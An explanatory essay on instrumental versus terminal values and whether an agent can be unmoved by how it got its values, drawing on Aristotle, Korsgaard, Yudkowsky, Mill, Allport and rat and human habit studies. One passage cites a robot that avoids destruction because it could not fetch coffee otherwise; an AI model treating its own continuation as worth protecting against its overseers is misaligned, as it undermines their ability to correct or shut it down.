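# Instrumental and terminal values, and whether an agent can be indifferent to why it has its values

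## The question and the terms it needs

An instrumental value is something an agent wants only as a means to something else; money is the usual example. A terminal value, which philosophers also call a final value or an end, is something an agent wants for its own sake, as most people want to be free of pain. The distinction goes back to Plato and Aristotle, and moral philosophers have mostly used it to ask which things are good.

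Every value an agent has also comes from somewhere, whether natural selection, upbringing, training or somebody's plan. A person who learns where a value came from has to judge whether that gives any reason to keep, revise or drop it. The problem belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what could make them true.

### The shopkeepers' daughter

A couple who keep a shop teach their daughter never to cheat, because cheats lose customers. She grows up, the shop closes, and she owns no business of her own, but she still will not cheat, even when a stranger would never find out. She also knows that her parents taught her this for the sake of their business.

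Should it matter to her that the shop is gone? One answer is that it shouldn't, because cheating is as bad as it ever was. Another is that she is still following a rule that has lost its point. A third, between these two, is that she has grounds to look at the rule again. People disagree partly because "why do you value that?" can mean at least four different things.

### Four answers to "why do you value that?"

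One answer gives the cause of her value, meaning the history that led her to have it, such as her parents' praise and scolding and the habit of counting out change in front of the customer. Philosophers also call this the value's origin. Even a complete account of it would explain how she came to be honest but leave open whether honesty is any good.

Another answer gives the function: the effect that led some process to select or keep the value, whether or not anyone intended that effect. Honest dealing brought customers back, and so the parents kept up the lessons. Function and intention can still part company. Suppose that honest shopkeeping families lasted mainly because wholesalers gave them credit, and that none of them noticed. Credit would then belong to the function of their honesty, though no parent ever taught honesty for the sake of credit. (Aristotle's "function of man" is something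 else, the activity characteristic of human beings, and he takes doing it well to be the human good. A function in the present sense carries no such verdict.)

The maker's purpose is what a parent, teacher, designer or god intended by giving an agent the value. Here the parents intended to protect their trade.

The last answer is a justifying reason, a consideration that counts in favour of holding the value. The person she might have cheated would lose money without having agreed to it, and her friends can rely on her. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) sharply distinguishes this from the other answers, because someone who wants a foundation for morality wants to know what justifies its claims, and an explanation of how moral practices arose does not supply that.

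A single fact can answer more than one of these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may be both a good reason for it and the government's motive. But ministers may have acted because they own shares in a firm that sells low-sugar drinks, which is not a reason in favour of the tax. The shopkeepers' motive did count in favour of honest dealing while there was a shop, but it was never the only reason to deal honestly.

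The daughter's own reply also needs checking. The reason she gives when someone asks her about honesty is evidence of what moves her, but it may or may not be a good reason. Othello, for example, kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so his reason doesn't justify the killing.

The shop's closing affects the four answers differently. It doesn't change the cause, which is in the past. Her honesty no longer has the effect that kept the lessons going, and the lessons can no longer achieve what her parents intended. One justifying reason, that cheating would lose the family its trade, no longer applies, but a cheated stranger would still lose as much as before. Whether the closing should change how she values honesty therefore depends on how much of the case for honesty rested on trade, and on whether a lost function or a frustrated purpose is itself a reason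 to change. Philosophers disagree mainly about the second question.

The answers are different for a parent's love for a child. Its causes include natural selection, the process by which inherited traits that leave more descendants become more common, and whatever care and culture add. Its function is to help offspring who carry the parent's genes survive. It has no maker's purpose unless a god intended it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues in the dialogue *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* that a maker who steered evolution towards love would explain little, because one would still have to explain how the maker came to prefer love. The justifying reasons concern the child, who needs care and whose life the parent shares. Yudkowsky remarks that mothers love their children for the children's own sake, not for their genes, and that they also love children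 they have adopted.

The biological "reason" for parental love is thus one that nobody ever had. In *The Evolution of "Why?"*, the abstract of a talk, Dennett cautions that "Mother Nature's reasons are not just like our reasons." He holds that human beings are the only living things that can represent, transmit and criticise reasons. A mother who learns about natural selection has nobody to argue with, whereas the daughter can argue with her parents about what they wanted, and they can tell her that they no longer want it.

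### Where a chain of means stops

Aristotle gives the classic argument that there must be terminal values at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Bridle-making serves riding, riding serves strategy, and strategy aims at victory. If an agent wanted each thing only for the sake of the next, Aristotle says, the process would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain". Each want would depend on the next for its point, and no want would have a point of its own. So an agent that wants anything must want something for its own sake.

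The argument gives every chain an end, but it does not show that all chains end in the same place. Aristotle allows a few pages later that there may be several ends. The argument also does not address the possibility that a chain loops back on itself.

A chain of wanting differs from a chain of justification, and the difference is important in the daughter's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives an example of a chain of justification. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good because it brings them pleasure. If the speaker is then asked what is good about pleasure, at some point the answer has to be "it just is". Korsgaard's *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* (1986) says that such a series could be stopped by something about which it is impossible or unnecessary to ask why.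 A terminal value need not meet that standard. The daughter's chain of wanting may end at "I just don't cheat" because she has no further goal in view, but it may still be an open question whether honesty deserves its place there.

Some philosophers doubt that value needs an end point at all. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, held that because the world keeps changing, an end in one context is a means in another, and a timeless list of ends is a mistake. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that all value is derivative. Even if something were good in itself, he claimed, we could not know it, so its goodness could play no part in our reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that something might still have such value even if we don't know whether anything does. Beardsley's doubt is about the value things have, so it has little bearing on the daughter, who may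 want honesty for its own sake even if nothing is good in itself. Dewey's point is more relevant to her case because it allows honesty to have been a means in the shop and an end afterwards.

Someone could also value honesty both for itself and for what it leads to. Aristotle says we choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for themselves and also for the sake of happiness. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates puts justice in the "fairest" class of goods, those a happy person loves for themselves and for their results. A value held in both ways counts as terminal, because an instrumental value is one the agent holds *only* for what it leads to. Finding out which kind a person has can take some testing.

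The content of a value is the state of affairs that would satisfy it. The content of the daughter's value is that she does not cheat, and it does not include full tills. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has because of its own internal properties, though many writers use the phrase loosely for whatever is good for its own sake. Something can be good for its own sake without having intrinsic value in the strict sense. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may well be good for its own sake, but it owes that value to what Lincoln did with it and would look the same without that history. Kagan's example concerns the history of the thing valued, while the daughter's problem concerns the history of her own valuing.

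### What it means to be indifferent to an origin

An agent is indifferent to the origin of a value if it knows how the value arose and does not treat that, in itself, as a reason to keep or change the value. The daughter can be indifferent in this sense and still use her history as evidence, for instance to work out which of her beliefs about honesty came from sales talk.

Asking whether an agent *can* be indifferent runs together a question about psychology, a question about consistency and a question about what is right.

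The psychological question is whether people who learn the history in fact stay unmoved. Korsgaard discusses a case where she thinks they would not. Bernard Mandeville, the eighteenth-century satirist, wrote that politicians invented virtue to keep their human cattle in line, though he denied that this made virtue unreal or not worth having. Korsgaard grants that an invention can be real and that Mandeville's story might do as an explanation, but she thinks our commitment to morality would not survive believing it. Why give up your heart's desire because some politician wants you docile? She offers no evidence for this prediction beyond its plausibility. It also seems to owe much of its force to the politicians' motives, since they were using the people they taught. The shopkeepers were looking after a business that fed their daughter, and it is easy to imagine her hearing the whole story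 and staying unmoved.

Her attitudes are consistent if they fit together. If she wants honesty for its own sake, she can learn that her parents wanted customers without contradicting herself. If she also believes that one should drop any rule whose original purpose has gone, she has a conflict to settle. The test is easy to pass because she will judge her upbringing by values it gave her. Yudkowsky makes the same point about evolution in *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*. He says that people who marvel that such a harsh process produced love are marvelling that their values match those same values.

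An agent can pass on both counts and still be wrong. A man might know that his father taught him to despise the neighbours in order to win a quarrel over a fence, yet feel nothing about it and never contradict himself. Most people would say that he has missed something, though they might disagree about what. Perhaps he has missed only that the neighbours don't deserve contempt, which would be true however he had come to feel it, or perhaps the contempt's history counts against it too. Upbringing is not always a ground for suspicion, however. Aristotle thought that only people brought up in good habits could profit from lectures on ethics, because they already have the starting points and don't at first need the reasons for them. On his view, the daughter's training may be what enables her to judge.

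There are three main answers to the question of rightness. The first is that origins are irrelevant, because how a value arose is a separate question from whether it is worth holding. The second is that origins can discredit a value. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, describes evolutionary debunking arguments as claiming that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that debunks them. The third is that values must serve their source. Korsgaard describes two related views, the older outlooks that justified ethics in the name of life's purpose and the view of Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf that only a lawgiver's command turns a useful precept into an obligation. On the first answer, the daughter carries on as before. On the second, a debunker asks whether her parents would have instilled the same conviction even if there were nothing wrong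 with cheating. On the third, her honesty would have ended when the shop did.

It saves work to take the checks in order. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, another essay by Yudkowsky, an organism that eats fatty food only as a means to reproduction would stop once it learned that the food no longer helped. For a value of that sort the failure of the means settles the matter, and the later questions hardly arise. For any value, then:

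1. Does the agent want the thing for its own sake, or only for what it leads to?
2. If it began as a means, has it become an end, or has the agent failed to notice that it no longer works?
3. What produced the value, and how does that differ from what the value aims at?
4. Can the agent know this history and be unmoved by it?
5. Does the history discredit the value?
6. Does the value have to serve the purpose that produced it?
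7. Does the history make the value less the agent's own?

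## Telling a terminal value from an instrumental one

The shopkeepers wanted honesty as a means, and their daughter says she wants it for its own sake. Her conduct mostly can't show whether she is right, because honest dealing usually pays, so a shrewd trader and an honest one give the same change. If she is only shrewd, she lost some of her reasons to be honest when the shop closed, though she may not have noticed. If honesty is a terminal value for her, the closing didn't change that.

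"For its own sake" is a loose phrase, however, and a formal model of choice makes the difference more exact.

### Where each kind of value sits in a decision

People rarely confuse means and ends in practice. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a man who pockets his car keys to go and buy chocolate, then takes them out again when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's stock. People get confused when they discuss their goals in the abstract, partly because English uses the same verb, "want", both for saving a sister's life and for giving her the penicillin that might save it.

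Yudkowsky first tries a definition in words: people desire instrumental values strictly on condition of what they expect to follow, and terminal values without any such condition. This soon runs into trouble. If saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would not save her. Yet nobody would conclude that he had only ever wanted her alive because he expected the Earth to survive. So he sets the words aside and describes an ideal decision-maker with four parts:

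- a list of possible outcomes: the sister lives, or the sister dies;
- a list of possible actions: give her penicillin, or don't;
- a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a table of conditional probabilities, which gives the chance of each outcome for each action: with penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living and a 0.1 chance of dying, and without it 0.3 and 0.7.

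The agent then works out the expected utility of each action. It multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

For giving penicillin, the sum is (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9. For withholding it, the sum is (1 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.7) = 0.3. The agent gives the penicillin because that action has the higher sum.

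Terminal values belong to the utility function. This model resolves the black hole puzzle because each outcome is a whole course of events. "She lives and the Earth survives" and "she lives and the Earth is destroyed" are separate outcomes with separate scores, and her life can add to the score of both.

Penicillin has no score of its own. The brother values it only because of the gap between the two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3. Suppose he comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure. He will then try to keep her off the drug, although his utility function is the same as before. This is what Yudkowsky means when he says that instrumental values live in the conditional probabilities. They change with the agent's beliefs about the facts, even while the utility function stays fixed.

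Strictly speaking, this simple model contains no instrumental values yet, since each action leads straight to an outcome. They appear when intermediate steps are added. If being in the car tends to get the shopper to the supermarket however he got in, he can plan in two stages, first aiming to be in the car and then looking for a way to get there. This intermediate goal is only a shortcut for planning, and he should drop it wherever it fails, as it would if he got into the car by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. He also doesn't need to value opening car doors for its own sake in order to open one. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky says, an agent that wanted only to pass on its genes could eat without wanting food for its own sake.

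### The type error

In programming, a type error occurs when a program supplies one type of data, such as text, where it needs another, such as a number. In Yudkowsky's model, outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility. Both are numbers, but they measure different things, as wind speed and temperature do. The type error is to treat an action's expected utility as another thing the agent wants.

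Yudkowsky argues against a philosopher who claims that everyone is selfish. According to this philosopher, a mother who says she cares about her son really wants the happiness of believing that he is well. But a mother may push her son out of the path of a truck and be killed, which will not make her happy. The philosopher replies that she still acted on the importance she attached to the decision.

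The original claim was about which outcomes the mother scores highly, whereas the reply is about the expected utility of what she did. An agent of this kind always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, whether it cares about its own moods, its son or the digits of pi. The reply therefore fits any motive, so it doesn't support the claim that hers was selfish. She has to imagine her son alive in order to choose, but she wants him to live, and her imagining it is not part of that outcome.

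The philosopher could give a better reply, that the mother foresaw years of grief and preferred to die. This is a claim about outcomes, so it can be true or false. An agent that cared only about its own states of mind would be indifferent between any two futures in which those states were the same, so a mother like that would not mind whether her son lived or whether he died without her ever finding out.

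### Asking what it is for

One way to find a terminal value is to keep asking someone what a thing is for until they have no further answer. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intrinsic value acknowledges that a person may also stop answering because they are tired of the questions.

People's answers often stop before they reach a terminal value. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may think less crime is the final goal. Yudkowsky notes that it can take a moment to see that less crime is a means to protecting people's lives and happiness. An opponent of the ban may agree about crime but also care about freedom, either as an end or as a means to something else. When the daughter says "I just don't cheat", she may have reached a terminal value, or she may be repeating what her parents told her when she was too young to understand repeat custom.

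A person asked why she doesn't cheat can also keep giving reasons after she has reached her terminal value. If she feels pressed for a further purpose, she will usually find one, and she can always say "because I'd feel bad otherwise." That may be true, but perhaps she would feel bad *because* she cares about not cheating.

Even when someone values a thing for no further reason, it may be unclear what kind of end it is. In the Stanford entry's example, someone who says that being healthy "just is" a good way to be may mean only that health is good for whoever has it. They can add without contradiction that a villain's good health is bad.

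### Cutting the link between means and end

Another method is to imagine different facts and check whether the person would still want the thing. Yudkowsky recommends dilemmas of the form "Would you do X if Y". If penicillin were going to melt his sister into a puddle, he would no longer want her to have it, so he never wanted it for itself.

A gentler version of the test keeps the end and offers a better way to reach it. Someone who drives to the supermarket only to get chocolate won't miss the drive if a chocolate pizza is delivered instead. But in Korsgaard's example, people who want a mink coat won't swap it for a plastic parka, even if the parka keeps out the cold better, so warmth can't be all they want.

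The method is most useful when a means serves nearly every purpose, because such a means seldom stops being useful on its own. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page in the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot will avoid an oncoming truck even if it has no fear of death, because it can't deliver the coffee if it is destroyed. Watching it dodge therefore doesn't show whether it values its own survival. A case where the coffee arrives only if the robot sacrifices itself would be more revealing, since a robot with no survival instinct might do that more readily than a human would.

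In practice, though, it is hard to cut every link. If the daughter is told that this customer will never find out, she may still be thinking of a colleague who might, or of what she would think of herself afterwards. She may also accept the supposition in words but still feel as she would in an ordinary shop, where people do find out. And if she stays honest with every link cut, the cause may be a habit that is no longer useful rather than a new end, and it would take further evidence to tell which. Yudkowsky himself warns that misleading dilemmas make this sort of inquiry, which he calls "cognitive archaeology", prone to error.

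### Moore's isolation test

In 1903, the English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a more drastic experiment. To find out what is good in itself, he considered which things we would judge good if they existed "in absolute isolation", with no consequences to confuse the judgement. According to the Stanford entry, Moore used the test against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. He found it absurd to say, as a hedonist must, that a world containing only pleasure is better than one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty.

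The test is about what is good, whereas the daughter needs to know what she wants. Roderick Chisholm first tried to turn Moore's idea into a definition: a state of affairs is intrinsically good if its goodness could be all the goodness in the world. Eva Bodanszky and Earl Conee showed that the details did not work. Chisholm then asked instead what attitude would be fitting towards a state of affairs if one contemplated it without regard to its circumstances or consequences. This version comes closer to the daughter's problem, and she can at least try it by picturing a customer leaving with the right change, stopping the story there, and seeing whether she is glad of it.

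The isolation test tends to fail because it removes too much. Cheating takes two people and something that belongs to one of them, so honesty can hardly exist alone in an empty universe. Someone applying the test therefore has to decide how much of the world to keep, and her verdict may depend on that choice. Moore's own principle of organic unities, which holds that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, adds another difficulty. He thought that awareness of a beautiful object has great value, though the awareness and the object each have little or none on their own, so someone who tested them separately would reject both.

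### The customer's overpayment

A numerical example helps explain why ordinary behaviour is such poor evidence. Suppose the daughter now works behind someone else's counter and a customer overpays. On a scale of how much she wants things, keeping the extra money is worth 20 to her and returning it is worth 0. If she keeps it and anyone finds out, she still gets the 20 but loses 60.

With a 40% chance of discovery, keeping the money has an expected utility of 20 − (0.4 × 60) = 20 − 24 = −4, so a purely instrumental agent returns it. A person who values honesty for its own sake also returns it, so we can't tell which kind of agent she is from the fact that she gave the money back.

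At a 10% chance, the sum is 20 − 6 = 14, so the purely instrumental agent keeps the money. Only someone who gives honesty a terminal weight of more than 14 still returns it. The model subtracts that weight from the utility of every outcome in which she has kept what wasn't hers, whether or not anyone knows.

| Chance of discovery | Expected utility of keeping, apart from honesty | Weight 0 | Weight 10 | Weight 15 |
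|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −4 | returns | returns | returns |
| 25% | 5 | keeps | returns | returns |
| 10% | 14 | keeps | keeps | returns |
| 0% | 20 | keeps | keeps | keeps |

The agent with a weight of 10 values honesty for its own sake, but less than it values the money, and it keeps the money at a 10% risk. An observer who saw only that choice might conclude that it doesn't value honesty in itself, but its choice at 25% would have revealed that it does. An agent can want something for its own sake and still give it up for something it wants more. In this example, only an agent with a weight above 20 stays honest at every level of risk.

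Even at 10%, there are other explanations for returning the money. She may put the risk at 40% where an observer puts it at 10%, and her choice depends on her own estimate. Or she may expect to feel guilty, and if avoiding the guilt is worth 15 to her, she will behave just like the person in the last column while caring only about her own comfort. If she would keep the money knowing that she would forget the whole thing by evening, then she was returning it to avoid guilt. She may also follow a rule never to cheat because working out the odds for each customer would be tiresome, in which case the rule is one of Yudkowsky's shortcuts and honesty is still a means.

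### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Moore's test is about whether a thing has its value in isolation from everything else, which is a different question from whether someone wants it as a means or as an end. Korsgaard argues in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) that philosophers had treated these two questions as one. As Langton (2007) puts her complaint, this confusion has got moral philosophy into a mess.

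One distinction is between final and instrumental goods. Another is between intrinsic and extrinsic goods. Something is extrinsically good if it gets its value from its relation to something else rather than having it in itself. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about how the two distinctions are related, including whether an end must have intrinsic value.

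Money is an easy case because it is good only as a means and only in relation to what it buys. Pleasure is the traditional example of a good that is both final and intrinsic. Cases are disputed when someone values a thing for its own sake because of facts outside it. Korsgaard's examples include a mink coat and "gorgeously enamelled frying pans". People may choose such things partly for their own sakes, she says, but on condition that they are useful. Nobody would have thought of coats if there were no cold weather.

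Korsgaard's examples also complicate the test of cutting the link. If the enamelled pan no longer cooks, its owner may lose interest in it, and the test would then class it as a mere means. On her view that would be a mistake, because the owner did value the pan for its own sake while it could cook. Honesty could work the same way. Someone might value fair dealing for its own sake among people who deal fairly in return, and stop once they don't, without having thought of it as a means to fair treatment.

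### Lincoln's pen and Princess Diana's dress

Kagan's example of the pen used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation belongs to the same group. He thinks the pen's continued existence may have value as an end, and that its destruction would diminish the value of the world. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) adds Napoleon's hat, a wilderness untouched by humans, and a dress that people value because it belonged to Princess Diana.

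People might value the dress only as a means, because it lets them feel connected to someone they find important. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen grant that a wish for connection may be part of what *causes* people to value the dress, but they deny that people therefore value it as something useful. They point out that people who care about the untouched wilderness go on caring even if they can never visit it. The wilderness is the better example, because people who never visit it have no contact with it. The dress is less clear, because its admirers might happily exchange it for something that brought them closer to Diana, such as a bundle of her letters.

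Other critics accept that something here is good for its own sake but deny that it is the dress. W. D. Ross held that only facts can have value of this kind, so what has value would have to be the fact that a dress with this history exists. The history is part of that fact, so the fact's value is intrinsic after all. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that the dress's existence matters only if the dress does, so the dress's value comes first. They also ask whether the valuable fact is that the dress exists, that it goes on existing, or that nobody wilfully destroys it. They trace the dispute to a disagreement about how to respond to value. If the only proper response is to prefer some states of the world and bring them about, then only states can have value. But people also respond to value by cherishing, protecting and respecting things.

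Ross's view is built into Yudkowsky's model, which assigns utility only to outcomes. The model can represent a curator's devotion to the dress only as high utility for futures in which the dress survives. That is enough to predict what the curator will carry out of a burning museum, but it may not fully describe devotion.

Tucker (2017) makes the most detailed attack in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*. Kagan says that the pen's value as an end is due mostly or wholly to its instrumental role in 1863. Tucker replies that the pen had instrumental value because what it brought about was valuable. This kind of dependence is transitive, so the pen is good because emancipation was good. Its value therefore derives from the value of something else, whereas final value is supposed to be underived. The same objection applies to Diana's dress, which would not have the value it has if she had led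 a villain's life. Its value depends on the worth of her life and not merely on her having owned it. Tucker suggests that all these objects have sentimental value, which people have mistaken for final value.

His argument works if "for its own sake" means that nothing else of value helps to explain the thing's value. Defenders of the examples need not accept that meaning. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen acknowledge that the dress owes its value to the importance of something else, but they deny that it is *conducive* to anything else. The pen isn't conducive to anything else either, since keeping it in a glass case today can't help to free slaves in 1863.

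Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, replies that if final value is whatever value isn't instrumental or a contribution to some larger whole, it includes things as varied as sentimental value and being a good tennis player, and no theory of value could be based on it. He adds that only states of affairs can be ends in the sense of goals. We can aim to preserve the dress or to talk to a person, but we can't have a dress or a person as a goal. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen had conceded that point, which is why they prefer "for its own sake" to "as an end". Tucker also warns against counting value twice. If a friendship is good only when it makes the friends happy, we should assign the value to the happy friendship and not add more for the friendship alone.

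These difficulties are serious for a theory of the good that takes final value as its basic concept, but they matter much less if the question is what an agent wants. A curator can want the pen to survive without any further aim, even if Tucker is right that the pen has only sentimental value. The pen's survival is then a terminal value for the curator, in the sense of "terminal" that applies to the daughter.

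The reason a person values something can differ from what caused her to value it. A collector may prize a dress because Princess Diana wore it, and may have come to admire Diana because of magazines that lay around the collector's childhood home. That Diana wore the dress is part of the dress's history, while the magazines are part of the history of the collector's valuing. If the dress turns out to be a copy, she has lost what she valued it for. If it turns out that the magazines praised Diana only to sell more issues, the dress is still what she thought it was, and she has learned something about how she came to value it.

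The customer's extra banknote looks like any other, and keeping it would be dishonest only because of how it got to the shop counter. The daughter's honesty therefore depends on the note's history. It doesn't follow that her honesty depends on its own history, which doesn't involve the note but does involve, in large part, her parents' wish for customers.

### Doubts about a sharp line

Dewey's objection, that the end of one activity is a means in the next, applies to the model's convenient assumption that the utility function stays fixed while beliefs change. He thought that solving one problem creates another, so people keep revising their aims. This is partly compatible with the model, which needs a fixed utility function only for the length of one decision, and within that time the distinction holds. But if Dewey is right, a test result holds only for the time when someone runs the test,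 and what the daughter found out about herself at twenty may no longer be true when she is forty.

Two values can also support each other without either being subordinate. A person may want to be honest and want her friends to trust her, and each helps to bring about the other. If that link were broken, she might still want both. In that case, each is an end and also a means to the other. The definitions allow for this, but it means that her values can't be drawn as a tree with a single root.

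Yudkowsky's model has the sharpest line between terminal and instrumental values, but in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* he says he fears that the human brain does not "strongly type" the difference. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" don't feel like different kinds of belief in the way that seeing feels different from hearing. People probably don't store the whole history of how they got their values, either. Introspection is therefore a weak guide to which values are terminal, and a means may feel exactly like an end.

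In *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares keep the two definitions apart, but say that instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful "in a well-functioning mind". Human minds may not always meet that condition. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another page of the same companion, describes human curiosity as interacting in complicated ways with other parts of the brain. People steer towards enjoyment they expect to feel as well as towards states of the world, and they feel fondly about their own curiosity and even about a raccoon's. There may be no clear answer to whether a person wants to know something for its own sake or for the pleasure of finding out.

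The daughter's honesty may likewise be part principle and part prudence, with some pride. Her choices can still narrow down how much of it is terminal. If she would return the money at a 25% risk of discovery but keep it at 10%, and neither guilt nor habit explains the difference, then honesty for its own sake is worth between 5 and 14 to her.

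## Telling a new end from a means that has outlived its use

That estimate leaves out habit, which is the hardest explanation to rule out. The daughter had given the right change thousands of times before she left home. She may still deal honestly because honesty has become an end for her, or because no one has reconsidered the rule since she learned it.

### Money, virtue and justice

In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argues that a means can turn into an end. He needed this idea because he held that only happiness is desirable as an end, yet admitted that some people want virtue for its own sake. His example is money, which people originally want only for what it buys. But money becomes associated with so many pleasures that some people end up wanting to own it more than they want to spend it. Mill says the same can happen with virtue. People first practise it because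 it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, and later they care about it without thinking of either.

Mill adds that when people come to want something for its own sake, it becomes part of their happiness. This protects his theory, perhaps too easily, since a miser's money then counts as part of his happiness just because he wants it. Whether or not it does, the miser wants the money with no further aim. Mill doesn't approve of every change from means to end. He thinks the love of money often makes people harmful to those around them, and that the love of virtue does the opposite.

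Later in the same chapter, Mill describes the other possibility for the daughter, which is habit. The will at first follows desire but can come under the control of habit, so that people keep doing what they no longer want, or want it only because they are used to doing it. He says that doing or wanting something out of habit gives us no reason to presume it is good in itself.

In David Hume's account of justice in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), by contrast, people first leave one another's property alone out of self-interest, because each gains if the others do the same. In a large society, a person's own stake in any single honest act becomes too remote to notice. People still approve of justice, Hume says, because they sympathise with those whom injustice harms. He also describes something close to the shopkeepers' lessons, in which parents teach honesty early because they see that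 an honest person is more useful to himself and to others.

If Mill is right, repeated pairing with good results was enough to attach the daughter to honesty, and she might mind keeping a stray coin from a vending machine as much as short-changing a pensioner. If her honesty rests on sympathy, as Hume's account suggests, she should mind the pensioner's loss much more. She may then also want the good of the people she deals with, which would keep her honest even if she had no shop.

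### Allport's sailor

The American psychologist Gordon Allport turned the idea into a general theory of adult motives. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) opposed psychologists such as Sigmund Freud and William McDougall, who traced all adult interests back to a few instincts. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a tree no longer feeds on its seed. In one of his examples, a man who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for the sea now that he is a rich banker.

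Allport's best example is a mother who never wanted her child. At first she looks after him because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes that he will support her when she is old. Over the years she comes to love him. He grows up to be a criminal and drains her money, the neighbours now criticise her for indulging him, and the law would let her leave. She stays with him anyway. The banker's first motive has merely gone, but hers would now be a reason to leave, so it can't be what keeps her there. However, Allport offers the story without data, as an illustration he expects readers to recognise.

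He does offer data on animals and workers. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. Rats trained on a long route to food kept taking it for a time after they had learned a shorter one. Another experimenter irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky solution. A month later the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often, though a microscope showed no irritation. Factory workers who had sped up to earn a bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended.

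McDougall had already objected to an earlier version of the theory. He argued that if practised activities acquire a driving force of their own, walking and dressing should become more and more compelling as people perfect them. Allport accepted that they usually don't, but answered that only unfinished skills motivate us. A learner is eager to drive, but once she has mastered driving, she does it to get somewhere. Allport thought science, art and love can hold people's interest for life because nobody ever perfects them.

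This answer is hard to apply to the daughter, who could give correct change by the age of ten. By Allport's reasoning, her counting should long ago have become a routine that serves some other motive. He could reply that being honest takes more than counting correctly, and that each new temptation poses a new problem. But then her motive is an interest in being honest, which is different from the old routine at the till.

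Allport came to draw a similar distinction. In 1940 the philosopher Peter Bertocci asked why every old mechanism doesn't become a self-sufficient drive, and others doubted that any available method could show that an adult motive had become independent of its childhood source. In later work Allport separated routines and addictions, which continue for a while after their original motive has gone, from the interests and values that make up a person's sense of self. He admitted that no simple test assigns a given motive to one group or the other, but proposed as a rough guide that a motive is independent of its origin to the extent that it seeks new goals.

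### Spoiling the reward

Experimental psychologists have since found a way to test whether an action still depends on its reward, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson introduced in 1981 with rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard procedure. Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less appealing while the rats are away from the lever, either by letting them eat as many as they like or by giving them pellets together with lithium chloride, which makes them sick. Finally, the rats get the lever back, but it no longer delivers anything, so they can't relearn what pressing it brings. A rat that presses in order to get pellets should now press less, because it remembers that the lever brings pellets and no longer wants them.

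After a moderate amount of training, rats press a lever less once sickness has made them dislike the pellets they press for. Adams and Dickinson also gave their rats a second kind of pellet that required no pressing. Rats that had come to dislike the pellets they worked for pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the other kind, so sickness alone could not explain the drop.

Longer training changes the result. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less when the food was spoiled, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. The usual explanation is that two systems control behaviour. One bases actions on their expected outcomes, the other links a cue directly to a response, and repetition shifts control from the first to the second.

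For a long time only one published experiment had found the same effect of training in people. In that experiment, which Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009, volunteers learned to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain patterns on a screen. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three days. Each then ate their fill of one snack. The three-day group was more inclined to keep pressing for the snack they no longer wanted.

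De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, and longer training did not produce stronger habits in any of them. In the first, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. A white square on the left of the screen signalled a shock to the left wrist unless the student pressed the left pedal within 750 milliseconds, and the right side worked the same way. One group of 36 practised twice with each signal, and the other 38 practised 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the student that this wrist would get no more shocks, and ran nine test trials with no shocks to either wrist. A student with a habit should have kept pressing the pedal for the safe wrist. Of the other four experiments, one used a loud noise, one used a task in which some rewards lose their value, and two were attempts to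 repeat Tricomi's procedure.

Small samples don't easily explain the failures. De Wit and colleagues used at least 24 people per group, and eight would have given them an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Tricomi's team had found. They suggest that such tasks may be insensitive to how much training people get, and they don't conclude that people lack habits. Pressing a pedal 33 times is also far less practice than a childhood behind a shop counter.

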